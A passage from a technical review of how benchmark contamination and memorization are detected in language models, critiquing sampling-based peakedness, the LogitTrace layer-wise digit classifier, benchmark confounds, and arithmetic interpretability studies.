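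|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 1 | 50% | 58% | 53% | 53% | 50% | 58% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 5 | 50% | 63% | 50% | 56% | 51% | 64% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 10 | 51% | 78% | 50% | 67% | 50% | 73% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 1 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 59% | 51% | 64% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 5 | 59% | 100% | 53% | 97% | 53% | 95% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 10 | 92% | 100% | 84% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Full | 1 | 50% | 100% | 52% | 64% | 50% | 77% |
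| Full | 5 | 51% | 100% | 58% | 100% | 51% | 98% |
| Full | 10 | 96% | 100% | 72% | 100% | 51% | 98% |

With rank 8 and ten copies, peakedness detected nothing on GSM8K, while perplexity reached 78% and Min-k% Prob 77%. Sela repeated this condition on nine random splits of the data, and peakedness averaged 50.2% and perplexity 75.7%. Changing $\alpha$, the temperature or the number of samples never raised peakedness above 53%. With a single copy, peakedness stayed at or near chance in all nine conditions, even where perplexity identified every leaked GSM8K problem after full fine-tuning.

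In one leaked problem, Martha has 18 crayons, loses half of them and buys 20 more, which leaves her with 29. After rank-8 training, the model's greedy answer was 42 and a random sample gave 38. The model had learned the format of GSM8K solutions but could not reproduce this one. After full fine-tuning, both outputs repeated the training solution.

Detection by peakedness scored 96% on GSM8K after full fine-tuning with ten copies. The leaked problems had an average peakedness of only 0.34, so about two-thirds of the samples differed from the greedy answer by more than the permitted edits. The method worked because the unseen problems had a peakedness of about zero.

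Full fine-tuning did not always produce such repetition. On MATH, peakedness stayed at 51% with ten copies, compared with 83% at rank 256. Sela has no firm explanation but mentions answer length, structure and vocabulary as possible causes.

Sela's ranking of the methods is the reverse of Dong and colleagues'. Sela attributes this to the absolute number of trainable parameters, since even rank 8 provides about 4 million of them in a 7-billion-parameter model. That cannot be the whole explanation, because full fine-tuning of Pythia 70M changed 70.4 million parameters and left peakedness at chance after three passes, while rank-8 training of Pythia 410M changed fewer than 0.8 million and brought it to 92% after 20 passes. Model size and training length evidently matter as well.

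In their comparisons, Dong and colleagues calculated perplexity on the published answer, while Sela calculated it on the question. Sela's version measures how familiar the question's wording is to the model, but a model could still compute the answer to a familiar question.

### What a flat distribution leaves open

Sela's experiment gives direct evidence that varied answers do not show a question was unseen. The leaked questions were deliberately included in the training data, and probability-based methods detected traces of them, but peakedness often remained at zero.

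The result applies to models of up to 410 million parameters whose fine-tuning data included the questions. Sela warns against extending it to larger models without further tests. Mathis (2025), in *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks*, tested a more realistic kind of exposure in four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. He collected 50 maths problems from web text that all four had been trained on and 50 that were new to them. On the held-out part of this set, peakedness classified problems correctly 48% of the time, and its score was often zero for both seen and new problems. This agrees with Sela's finding, but the test used only 30 held-out problems per model.

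Min-k% Prob did little better in that test, scoring 56%, not significantly above chance. Its success in Sela's experiment may therefore depend on fine-tuning that repeats a small set of problems. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024), a review of 50 papers, likewise reports that methods for identifying individual training items can perform about as well as random guessing on pretraining data.

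None of this shows that memorized answers come with flat distributions, because a question can be in the training data without the model having memorized its answer, as the crayon problem illustrates. In Mathis's test, the four models solved 28% of the seen problems and 20% of the new ones, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Exposure may have produced few memorized answers for any method to find.

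### What a peaked distribution leaves open

High peakedness shows that a model's outputs are nearly identical, but not why. This argument rests on how the score works, and Sela's experiment does not test it.

Suppose a model gives 168 a probability of 0.90 as the answer to "7 times 24", 164 a probability of 0.05, and five other numbers 0.01 each. If each number is a single token, sampling at a temperature of 0.8 produces 168 about 96% of the time. The expected peakedness is then 0.96, far above the threshold, whether the model recalled the product or multiplied the numbers. For a short answer with one right value, peakedness is roughly an estimate of the top answer's probability.

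The same model could score close to zero if asked to explain the multiplication in 100 tokens. It might reach 168 every time but word each explanation differently, and edit distance counts those differences. The score would change with the length of the requested answer, though the model could have arrived at 168 the same way in both cases.

Dong and colleagues designed their method for longer outputs, where the problem is less severe but remains, because a capable model may also settle on one standard way to write a simple program or solution. In tests by He and colleagues, the method flagged 18–33% of the maths problems they treated as clean because they appeared after the models' release.

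Sela's unseen GSM8K problems produced no such false alarms, but they were a lenient test. Models this small probably could not solve most of the problems, so they would have reliably computed few of the answers in the unseen group. That group's near-zero peakedness shows how the method scores questions that a model can neither recall nor solve, but it doesn't show how often the method would flag a correctly computed answer as memorized.

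Mistaking computed answers for memorized ones could also distort test scores. Dong and colleagues propose correcting a contaminated score by discarding duplicate samples and any sample within two edits of the greedy answer. After one model was fine-tuned for 20 passes over the leaked problems, this correction lowered its success rate from 93.0% to 30.8%. Before any exposure, it lowered the rate only from 21.9% to 20.9%. But if a model computed 168 and its greedy answer was just that number, the correction would discard every sample that gave 168, as it would if the model had memorized the answer.

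## Layer-by-layer digit predictions on leaked maths problems

Repeated sampling uses only a model's finished text, so it cannot test the claim that recalled answers settle in early layers. LogitTrace, which He and colleagues first posted in September 2025 as MemLens, was designed around that claim. It tracks the model's relative scores for the ten digits from layer to layer, and a small classifier uses those curves to predict whether a maths problem was in the training data.

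### From a margin to 24 features

He and colleagues' definition of memorization requires a margin over every alternative, but their detector does not apply it. The detector's training labels come from a different test, and none of its features measures the gap between the top answer and the runner-up.

For each problem, the detector works as follows:

1. It gives the model the problem, followed by the word "Answer:", and runs the model once. The model has no chance to write out any working.
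2. At the position where the answer would begin, it applies the logit lens to every layer.
3. It discards all tokens except digits and rescales the digit probabilities so that they add up to one.
4. It calculates the entropy of these ten probabilities and records the largest of them.
5. It adds the change in each of these 12 numbers since the previous layer, which makes 24 features per layer.

If $P_\ell(d)$ is the probability that the lens gives digit $d$ at layer $\ell$, the third step is

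$$p_\ell(d) = \frac{P_\ell(d)}{\sum_{j=0}^{9} P_\ell(j)}$$

The classifier is a convolutional network with about 79,000 parameters. It detects patterns in short runs of neighbouring layers, averages the results over the whole depth of the model, and labels the problem contaminated or clean.

### Detection rates on four models

He and colleagues tested three of Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For the Qwen models, the contaminated problems came from Math500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from the 1983–2024 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. Of these, they kept only problems that the model could complete word for word. The matched text was the wording of the problem, although the first version of the paper calls it the "gold answer". The clean problems came from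 AIME 2025, LiveMathBench and Minerva Math. For Llama, the researchers moved Math500 to the clean group.

On the original wording, the detector's AUROC was between 0.905 and 0.982. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen contaminated problem scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a fixed threshold, LogitTrace and the output-distribution method, which measures how closely repeated samples agree, flagged these shares of each group:

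| Model | LogitTrace: contaminated | LogitTrace: clean | Output distribution: contaminated | Output distribution: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 5.6% | 64.7% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 89.4% | 5.6% | 71.3% | 19.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7% | 12.8% | 60.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.5% | 14.8% | 78.0% | 33.0% |

The output-distribution method raised more false alarms than LogitTrace on every model. The difference was larger on reworded problems, where the output-distribution method flagged 45.3% of the clean items for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 2.2% for LogitTrace.

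Perplexity was a stronger baseline on the original wording. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it caught 96.1% of contaminated problems and had a false alarm rate of 3.8%, both better than LogitTrace. For Qwen3-8B, however, it wrongly flagged 39.7% of the clean problems. LogitTrace's main advantages over perplexity were its consistency across models and its better detection of most altered problems.

The researchers created the altered problems by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rephrase each problem, make minor changes to its wording or translate it into French, without changing any numbers or formulas. LogitTrace's detection rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 95.6% to 63.1% on rephrased problems and to 20.0% on translated ones. The rate on translated problems was 46.4% for Llama, 64.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 78.1% for Qwen3-8B.

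A French translation has the same answer as the original. The low detection rate for Qwen2.5-7B could mean that the model failed to recall the answer when the problem was in French, or that the detector had been responding to familiar wording. The researchers did not label which answers the model had memorized, so the detection rates cannot be used to separate these explanations.

The scores may also be somewhat too high, because He and colleagues set aside 20% of the problems for validation and kept the version of the classifier that performed best on them. If the reported scores come from those same problems, scores on new problems would probably be slightly lower.

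### Whether contaminated problems commit earlier

He and colleagues report that one digit dominated the model's predictions within the first ten layers on contaminated problems, while on clean ones the model stayed uncertain for longer. They describe this as a shortcut in which the model settles on an answer before doing the processing a solution would require.

They are more cautious when describing how they designed the features. They had expected contaminated problems to "lock onto" the correct digit early, but found this an oversimplification because several digits often stayed active across the layers. They therefore gave the classifier the full curves so that any difference between the groups could be used. A high AUROC shows that the two groups' curves differ, but not necessarily in timing.

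The average curves that illustrate early commitment cover only the problems that the classifier labelled correctly. A classifier that associates early commitment with contamination will make its mistakes on contaminated problems where the model commits late and clean problems where it commits early. Leaving out those problems exaggerates the difference between the two groups.

Retraining the classifier on fewer layers gives more direct evidence. The researchers used only the first third or the first half of each model's layers and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of contaminated problems the classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

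| Layers used | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 68.7% | 64.5% |
| First half | 81.4% | 75.8% |
| All | 95.2% | 88.9% |

He et al. conclude that early layers already hold strong signs of memorization. However, if there were equal numbers of contaminated and uncontaminated problems, a detector that flagged every problem would find all the contaminated ones and be right half the time, for an F1 score of 66.7%. Compared with that baseline, the first third of the layers gave the classifier almost no useful signal. The first half contained a useful signal, but much of the detector's success came from the later layers.

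Two further steps in the method make its results hard to read as evidence about confidence. The first is the rescaling to digits. Suppose that at layer 8 the lens gives all ten digits together a probability of 0.0001, and that the digit 7 has 0.00008 of it. The feature for 7 is then

$$\frac{0.00008}{0.0001} = 0.8$$

The model appears to have almost settled on 7, although the lens gives 99.99% of the probability to tokens that are not digits. All the features for that layer would be the same if the digits had a total probability of 0.9999 in the same proportions. This matters most in the early layers, where the lens often predicts nonsense or common words, and digits may have hardly any probability.

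The researchers applied the rescaling to both groups, so it does not by itself create a difference between them. If the digit curves differ, the problems or the model's processing of them must differ too. But a dominant digit in an early layer may be only a slight preference among tokens that all have very low probability at that layer.

Measuring only the ten digits may also miss the answer for Llama. Its tokenizer encodes a number of up to three digits as one token, so 168 is a single token, different from "1". If the researchers counted only single-digit tokens, their features would leave out most AIME answers, which are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

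In the second step, just before the classifier, the researchers normalize each feature for each problem by subtracting its average over all layers and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose the largest digit probability in a four-layer model is 0.10, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.12 on one problem, and 0.10, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.90 on another. After normalization both sequences become −1, −1, 1, 1, so the classifier cannot distinguish the small rise from the large one.

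LogitTrace therefore detects contamination from the shape of the curves, not from the level of confidence. That shape can still reflect timing, since a curve that rises at layer 5 stays high for more layers than one that rises at layer 20. The method's success does not support the claim that a large probability gap indicates recall, because the normalization removes the size of any gap before classification.

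### Leaked and newer benchmarks differ in other ways

Even a real difference in timing could have a cause other than exposure, because the contaminated and clean problems came from different benchmarks, which differ in date, style, subject and perhaps difficulty. If predictions settle earlier on easy problems than on hard ones, as they did in image classifiers, they would settle earlier on the group with more easy problems even if the model had been trained on neither group.

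The reason for treating the clean problems as unseen is also partly wrong. According to He and colleagues, the clean benchmarks came out after the Qwen models, but Minerva Math dates from 2022. That benchmark may still be clean in practice. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of Math500 problems exactly, but only one of the 272 Minerva Math problems (0.37%). The model had evidently memorized much of Math500 but shows little sign of having memorized Minerva Math.

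In the versions that Wu and colleagues used, AIME 2025 has 30 problems and LiveMathBench has 100. If He and colleagues used every problem from sets of these sizes, Minerva Math made up about two-thirds of their clean group. Minerva Math consists of university-level science questions whose answers include decimals and formulas. A classifier that looks only at digits could therefore learn to separate whole-number answers from other answers without learning anything about memorization.

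This confound is even clearer for Llama. All of its contaminated problems came from AIME, and all of its clean problems except those from AIME 2025 came from elsewhere. A detector that only recognized AIME's style would therefore score well. Comparing AIME 2025 with earlier AIME exams would be a simple partial check, although the 2025 exam's 30 problems are too few for a precise result.

Other researchers have shown how much such differences can contribute. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) examined datasets used to evaluate methods for detecting training data. Simple classifiers reliably distinguished seen texts from unseen ones without access to the model, so a detector can score well on those datasets without detecting anything the model remembers. *WildTrace* (2026), a benchmark for the same kind of detector, compared texts that were all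 absent from the training data but came from different domains. Detection scores still differed substantially between domains, and AUROC was higher than it should have been.

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three other contamination detectors on 25 models and got the correct result in 201 of 335 cases. One detector combines many weak signals, such as perplexity, over a whole dataset and compares the result with that of an unseen set. It produced false alarms when the two sets differed in kind, even when they were the training and test parts of the same benchmark.

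None of these studies tested LogitTrace, and its features differ from those of the methods they examined. But they show that a classifier can reach an AUROC above 0.9 without any information about the model. Training a text-only classifier on He and colleagues' two groups would show how much of their result could come from differences in the text alone.

The same objection applies to He and colleagues' transfer test. They applied the detector for Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the maths questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, without knowing which of them the model had seen. The detector labelled 94.9% of the questions "seen-like", and the model's accuracy was 33 percentage points higher on these than on the rest. The researchers suggest that much of the model's success may come from recall. But a detector that responded to easy questions would produce the same accuracy difference, and one that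 responded to MMLU's format could flag nearly every question.

### Remembering the question is not remembering the answer

The contaminated label also depends on whether the model can complete the wording of the question, rather than on whether it has memorized the answer. A model that has memorized a question may still compute the answer.

In one example, Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model supplied the rest of the question, which asks when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and then worked through a solution to reach the correct answer, 7. It must have recalled the question, since nobody could infer the rest from those opening words. But it could have computed the answer, because $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power exactly when $n$ divides 24, and 24 has seven divisors greater than 1. The model may have recalled the solution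 as well, but we can't tell from its output.

Such cases weaken a second measure that Wu and colleagues use, the share of incomplete problems that a model answers correctly. Given only the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of Math500 problems correctly, almost the same as the share it completed exactly. It answered only 2.0% correctly on LiveMathBench. These results are strong evidence that Math500 was in the training data, but the model could have recalled the missing text and then solved the problem, rather than recalling the answer.

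He and colleagues make a similar inference from a question about the smallest angle by which a regular pentagon must turn to match its original position. The model answered 72 degrees, and it gave the same answer when the prompt contained only the keywords "minimum rotation degrees, regular pentagon, symmetry", which the researchers consider unlikely to come from reasoning. But the keywords contain everything needed to divide 360 by 5. When the researchers asked about other polygons, the model answered 60 for a hexagon and 80 (360 divided by 4.5) for an impossible polygon with 4.5 sides. The training data is unlikely to contain a 4.5-sided polygon, so the model was probably applying the formula, and it may have computed the pentagon's answer the same way.

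Exact completion is also imperfect evidence that a model memorized a question. As a detector, it flagged between 8.7% and 14.4% of the clean problems in their original wording. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems exactly when given the first 80% of the text, although the contest took place after the model's release. It completed none when given only 60%. Many AIME problems end with stock phrases such as "find m + n", which a model can supply without having seen the problem. Some problems in LogitTrace's contaminated group could have qualified this way, especially if the model had to complete only a short ending.

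The prompt asks for an answer with no working, and a model with 7 billion parameters can seldom solve a contest problem in a single pass through its layers. The model therefore probably computed no answer to many of the clean problems, and the slow, diffuse curves on the hard ones may reflect guessing. The test includes no group of problems for which the model demonstrably computed the answers, so it cannot show that computed answers settle later than recalled ones.

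### What fine-tuning on clean problems adds

The strongest evidence from He et al. comes from an experiment that changes the model but keeps the problems the same. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on problems from the clean group for 32 epochs, using LoRA at several ranks, and then applied the existing detector.

| LoRA rank | Trainable parameters | Problems reconstructed exactly | Problems flagged |
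|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0 | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| 8 | 20 million | 27.2% | 14.9% |
| 16 | 40 million | 41.8% | 19.0% |
| 32 | 80 million | 52.2% | 29.7% |
| 64 | 170 million | 58.9% | 38.0% |
| 128 | 340 million | 69.8% | 39.9% |
| 256 | 670 million | 75.9% | 44.3% |
| 512 | 1.3 billion | 78.5% | 45.1% |

The source, date and difficulty of the problems were the same in every row, so they cannot explain why the detector flagged more problems after fine-tuning. The training must have changed the digit curves, and the number of flags rose with the number of problems the model could reconstruct. This is good evidence that the detector responds to an effect of training on a problem.

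This result is weaker evidence that the detector responds to memorization of those particular problems. The researchers report no results for similar problems left out of the fine-tuning. Thirty-two passes over a small set can change how a model processes all maths problems, for example by raising the probability it assigns to a certain style of text. If the flagged share of left-out problems also rose to 45%, the detector would be responding to that general change.

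The increase also only partly explains the main result. At rank 512 the model reconstructed 78.5% of the problems and the detector flagged 45.1%, so the detector caught at most 57% of the reconstructed ones. In the main test it flagged 95.7% of the problems that Llama had reconstructed from older AIME papers. The gap could exist because memories from fine-tuning differ from those formed during original training, or because much of the 95.7% came from differences between the benchmarks.

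The same question arises in the first row, where Llama was not fine-tuned. It reconstructed 17.8% of these supposedly clean problems, but the detector flagged only 2.2%. If Llama reconstructed the problems from memory, the detector missed at least about seven in eight of those it reconstructed. If Llama inferred them from predictable wording, exact reconstruction is an unreliable label for the contaminated group too.

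The experiment also does not show that the model recalled answers. He and colleagues describe the training text as problems joined end to end and do not mention solutions. If the text contained no solutions, the model could not have memorized them from this training, yet the detector's flags still increased. For one problem they followed closely, the predicted probability of contamination rose from 0.20 in the original model to 0.98 at rank 256. They note that one digit came to dominate the early layers even when it was wrong, which might reflect a mistaken recollection but cannot be recall of the correct answer.

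In their discussion of limitations, He and colleagues call the detector's predictions diagnostic evidence, not proof that a problem was in the training data. The fine-tuning experiment supports this limited claim. The first version of their paper claimed that the experiment rules out spurious correlations, which a test without untrained problems cannot do.

### A matched design

An experiment could remove most of these doubts by randomly choosing which problems to train on. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, used this approach for other detectors. When they compared seen and unseen texts from different collections, a classifier given only the text separated them with an AUROC of about 0.95. When they split a single collection at random and trained a model on one half, the text-only classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.54, close to chance. Any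 signal a detector finds after a random split is therefore much more likely to come from the training.

Shihab and colleagues also ran a second experiment with a control for chance differences between the halves. They took Pythia 160M and continued its training twice, once with 200 questions from a reading-comprehension benchmark mixed into the text and once without them. Everything else was the same, and they repeated the pair of runs with five random seeds. They then compared the detector's scores on the 200 trained questions with its scores on 200 held-out ones:

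$$D = (\text{trained} - \text{held-out})_{\text{with questions}} - (\text{trained} - \text{held-out})_{\text{without}}$$

Suppose a detector flags 45% of the trained questions and 30% of the held-out ones in the first model, and 12% and 10% in the second. Then $D$ is 15 − 2 = 13 percentage points. Looking only at the trained questions would suggest an effect of 33 points (45% against 12%), but 20 of those points also appear on the held-out questions (30% against 10%).

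Training on answers without the questions at first seemed to leave a detectable trace, but the same difference appeared in the control model, which had not trained on those answers. Exact copies of the questions did leave a stronger trace than paraphrases.

For LogitTrace, the experiment would need a few additions. The problems should be new, of one type, and simple enough that the unmodified model can answer them without written working. Researchers would then assign them at random to four groups:

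| Group | Text in the training data | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| A | Question and correct answer | |
| B | Question and wrong answer | Whether an answer came from memory |
| C | Question only | Familiarity with the wording |
| D | Nothing | General effects of fine-tuning |

Group A alone would be ambiguous because the model could already compute those answers before training. Using problems it could not solve would remove the ambiguity, but the recalled answers would then come from harder problems than the computed ones. Group B avoids both issues. If the model repeats a wrong answer from its training text, and did not give that answer before training or in the paired run without the questions, it almost certainly memorized it. Correct answers in group D are computed, since the model never saw those problems.

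The researchers should also record the total probability of all digits and the unnormalized gap at every layer, so that a slight preference among unlikely tokens does not count as commitment. If the memorized answers in group B settled earlier than the computed answers in group D, and the answers in group C did not, early commitment would be a sign of recall, at least for problems of that type. If groups B and C both settled early, LogitTrace would be detecting familiar questions. If group D also settled earlier than before the fine-tuning, at least part of the effect would come from the fine-tuning itself.

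## Multiplication and addition: computed answers with high confidence

The LogitTrace experiments had no comparison group of answers shown to be computed. Arithmetic comes closest to providing one, because researchers can generate more problems than any model could store, and several groups have traced how models solve them.

### Evidence that models compute sums

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on adding numbers of one to six digits. The model had to answer without writing out any working, and it got 93.63% of the sums exactly right. In a preprint of the study, Yan reported an overall accuracy of 97.29%, with 100% for one- and two-digit numbers, 99.7% for three digits and 95.3% for six.

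The 900,000 six-digit numbers form 810 billion ordered pairs, about a hundred for every parameter in Llama. The model cannot have stored each sum separately. If it adds most pairs correctly, it must be using a procedure that also works on pairs that were not in its training data.

The number of possible problems is weaker evidence against memorization for short sums, because there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers and the training data may contain all of them. Researchers have to examine a model's internal computations to find out how it answers these problems.

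In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested which components of Llama-3-8B and three other models affect the answers to prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced one component's activations at a time with those from an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the answer probabilities changed. A few attention heads carried the numbers to the last position in the prompt. The feed-forward parts of the middle and late layers then raised the logit of the right answer.

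In each of those layers, about 200 neurons (1.5% of the total) were enough. A neuron here is one of the weighted terms that Haviv and colleagues switched off in their idiom experiments. Most of the important neurons each responded to a simple pattern. One was active when a subtraction's result lay between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues call each such rule a heuristic and the collection a "bag of heuristics".

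Researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one heuristic. For addition, these neurons handle 501,501 problems, the number of ordered pairs of whole numbers that sum to 1,000 or less, so the model cannot be using one neuron per equation.

The researchers also tested whether the model depends on the heuristics. For each problem it had answered correctly, they switched off neurons whose rules matched that problem. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules.

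Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization", although they also describe the heuristics as memorized rules. The answer 158 to "226 − 68 =" is still computed, because the model must combine several stored rules to reach it, and the same rules help with subtractions that were not in its training data.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a similar combination in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another looks up the last digit, using the stored fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

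The same lookup was active when the model completed a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so adding 36 to the year before gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the lookup with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is strong evidence of calculation, because a memorized citation would not have depended on digit addition. The model's own explanation is less reliable. When the researchers asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which did not match the computation they had traced.

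### How small contributions add up to a large gap

The bag of heuristics also explains how a computed answer can end with a large gap. Suppose neuron $n$ has activation $a_n$ and adds the vector $v_n$ to the residual stream in proportion to it, and let $u_i$ be the column of the unembedding matrix for token $i$. The neurons' contribution to the logit gap between 158 and a rival such as 157 is roughly

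$$z_{158} - z_{157} \approx \sum_n a_n\,(v_n \cdot u_{158} - v_n \cdot u_{157})$$

The approximation ignores the final rescaling and the other parts of the model. A neuron that favours every number from 150 to 180 equally doesn't change the logit gap between 158 and 157, but one that favours even numbers widens it. If 20 neurons each added only 0.3 to the gap, it would be 6, and 158 would be $e^6$, or about 400, times as probable as 157.

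Nikankin and colleagues describe the resulting probability as high. They also found that, on average, more heuristic neurons matched the problems Llama got wrong than the ones it got right, but together those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support. A small confidence margin on such a problem could therefore come from a faulty calculation.

Studies of arithmetic more often report accuracy than probability. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested several models on problems with numbers from 0 to 100, again without written working:

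| Problem | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 99.8% | not tested | not tested |
| A + B | 96.2% | 95.3% | 58.4% | 55.9% |
| A × B | 93.7% | 73.7% | 13.1% | 31.6% |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 97.7% | not tested | not tested |

A model can be accurate without being confident. If it gave the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and every other number a lower one, it would be right every time as long as it always chose the most probable token. But if the model is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so high accuracy means high average confidence.

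As with the idioms, the gap is at least $2p_1 - 1$, where $p_1$ is the top answer's probability. For A + B + C, Llama-3-8B would have an average $p_1$ of 0.994 if calibrated, and so an average gap of at least 0.988. A gap below 0.5 requires $p_1$ to be below 0.75, more than 0.25 short of certainty. Because the average shortfall would be only 0.006, at most 2.4% of answers could have a gap that small.

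So many computed answers are confident that the gap would be almost useless as a sign of recall. Even if every recalled answer had a gap of at least 0.5, seeing one would multiply the odds of recall by at most 1/0.976, or about 1.02.

This estimate assumes that Llama is calibrated on these sums, which its accuracy alone cannot establish. It also assumes that the model computes most of them. That is plausible because there are about 1.03 million ways to choose the three numbers, and the model handles much longer additions that it cannot have stored.

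The result would not carry over to every model or prompt. Pythia gets most products wrong, so its confidence on multiplication should be much lower if it is calibrated at all. Llama-3-8B got 96.2% of two-number sums right with the prompt "A + B =" and 100.0% with "The sum of A and B is". Its probabilities probably changed with the wording too, although the sums were of the same kind.

### When a sum becomes visible in Llama 3

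Recalled and computed answers might become visible at different layers even if they end with equally large gaps. Several experiments show the layers at which computed answers become visible in versions of Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers.

Mamidanna and colleagues measured how long the model could delay combining the numbers in a problem. At each position, they replaced the activations with their average over other problems that had the same token there. This kept general information, such as the fact that the task was addition, but removed any information about the other numbers in the problem.

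On A + B + C, withholding that information for the first 15 layers barely reduced the model's accuracy, but withholding it for 16 made accuracy collapse. The researchers then let the last position read from the others in only two layers, numbered 15 and 16 (counting from 0), so that it had to finish the calculation alone. This reduced model still solved 99.5% of the problems the full model had solved.

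They also blocked the last position from reading the numbers at individual layers of the full model. Blocking layer 15 caused a large drop on every task. The last position, where Llama produces its answer, therefore depends on information that arrives about halfway through the model, so it probably cannot hold a finished answer much earlier. The account is less complete for multiplication, where the reduced model kept only 71.0% of the correct answers.

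Yan trained linear probes on the same position, the last one before the answer. The probes could decode the type of expression, such as whether the larger number came first, from fairly early layers. They could decode the carries from about layer 14 and the sum from about layer 16, and both almost perfectly by layer 19. Yan then used the logit lens on 1,000 additions of three-digit numbers to find the first layer at which the correct token ranked highest.

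| Measurement | Layers |
|---|---|
| Numbers reach the last position (Mamidanna and colleagues) | 15–16 |
| Probe identifies the answer among 1,000 numbers (Nikankin and colleagues) | from 16 |
| Probe identifies the sum within a range of ten (Yan) | 16–19 |
| Logit lens puts the answer in the top three (Mamidanna and colleagues) | around 24 |
| Logit lens puts the answer first (Yan) | 23–32, most often 29 |
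| Probe identifies each digit of a three-digit sum (Yan) | best after about 28 |

The studies number the layers slightly differently, but this shifts results by at most one layer. The logit lens still finds the answer many layers after the earliest probes do. In about 45% of Yan's additions, the correct token first ranked highest at layer 29 or later. It may not have kept that rank in every layer afterward, so the prediction depth could be later still.

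Yan's probes also gave different results for the layer at which the last digit can be identified. One probe could distinguish the sums from 500 to 509, which differ only in their last digit, by layer 19. Another, which had to identify last digits across all three-digit sums, reached its best accuracy only after about layer 28. In the preprint, the first probe had 400 examples of each sum, while the second had 1,000 problems covering a much wider range. Part of the delay may therefore come from how Yan trained the probes, not from the model.

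Yan concludes that the order in which these quantities appear favours calculation over memorization. The order is suggestive, but probes could fully read the carries and the sum at about the same depth, whereas the method taught in school requires the carries before the sum. Yan acknowledges that probes cannot show whether the model uses the information they detect.

Another result is consistent with both computed and memorized answers. A probe that Yan trained to read the hundreds digit in addition was also right about 90% of the time on subtraction and 80% on multiplication, at its best layers. The model apparently represents the results of all three operations in a similar way. But it would probably represent a recalled number that way too, since it has to write the number with the same tokens.

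The late lens readings fit the claim that computed answers take longer to appear than recalled ones, but they do not confirm it, because Yan did not test recalled answers. Chen, Han and Miyao found a similar late rise for memorized passages, so a late reading does not show that the model calculated the answer.

### 7 times 24 in Qwen 2.5 7B

In a 2026 forum discussion, two people shared experiments that applied several instruments to the same kind of multiplication problem. They used Qwen 2.5 7B, a 28-layer model that writes 168 one digit at a time.

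The discussion began with an attempt to read the model's method as text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had introduced a pair of language models for this purpose in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The first describes an activation in text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The researchers train both to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, and they warn that the descriptions can include false details.

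The forum post applies such a pair to layer 20 of Qwen. For 7 × 24, the descriptions mentioned other multiplications whose stated results had the correct next digit in the correct position: 9 × 12 = 108 before the model wrote "1", 2 × 8 = 16 before "6", and 12 × 14 = 168 before "8". Across the problems tested, the digit matched Qwen's output 90.5% of the time, compared with 15% when the pairs were shuffled.

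This seemed to show that Qwen had nearly finished the multiplication by layer 20, but the logit lens gave the eventual digit hardly any probability at that layer. When every 6 in a description was changed to a 7 and the activation rebuilt from the edited text was inserted into Qwen, the output changed to 7 in only about 5% of cases.

The describing model may have done some of the arithmetic itself, since it began as a copy of Qwen. In a test on 137 digits that Qwen got wrong, the descriptions indicated Qwen's wrong digit in 88 cases and the correct digit in only one. The describing model was therefore not correcting Qwen's arithmetic, but it could have been making the same mistakes.

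A member of Anthropic's interpretability team replied with a patching experiment. For products such as "7x24=168", he recorded the residual stream at the equals sign and at each digit of the answer. He then replaced these activations with ones associated with a different answer and measured how often the model produced that answer. The replacements came from three sources:

- the average over problems with a particular digit in a particular place
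- the average over problems with exactly the same answer
- a single problem with the new answer

The second kind of average is useful because it weakens what is specific to each pair of numbers and keeps what the pairs share. For example, 7 × 24, 8 × 21 and 12 × 14 all equal 168, so averaging their activations keeps any representation of 168.

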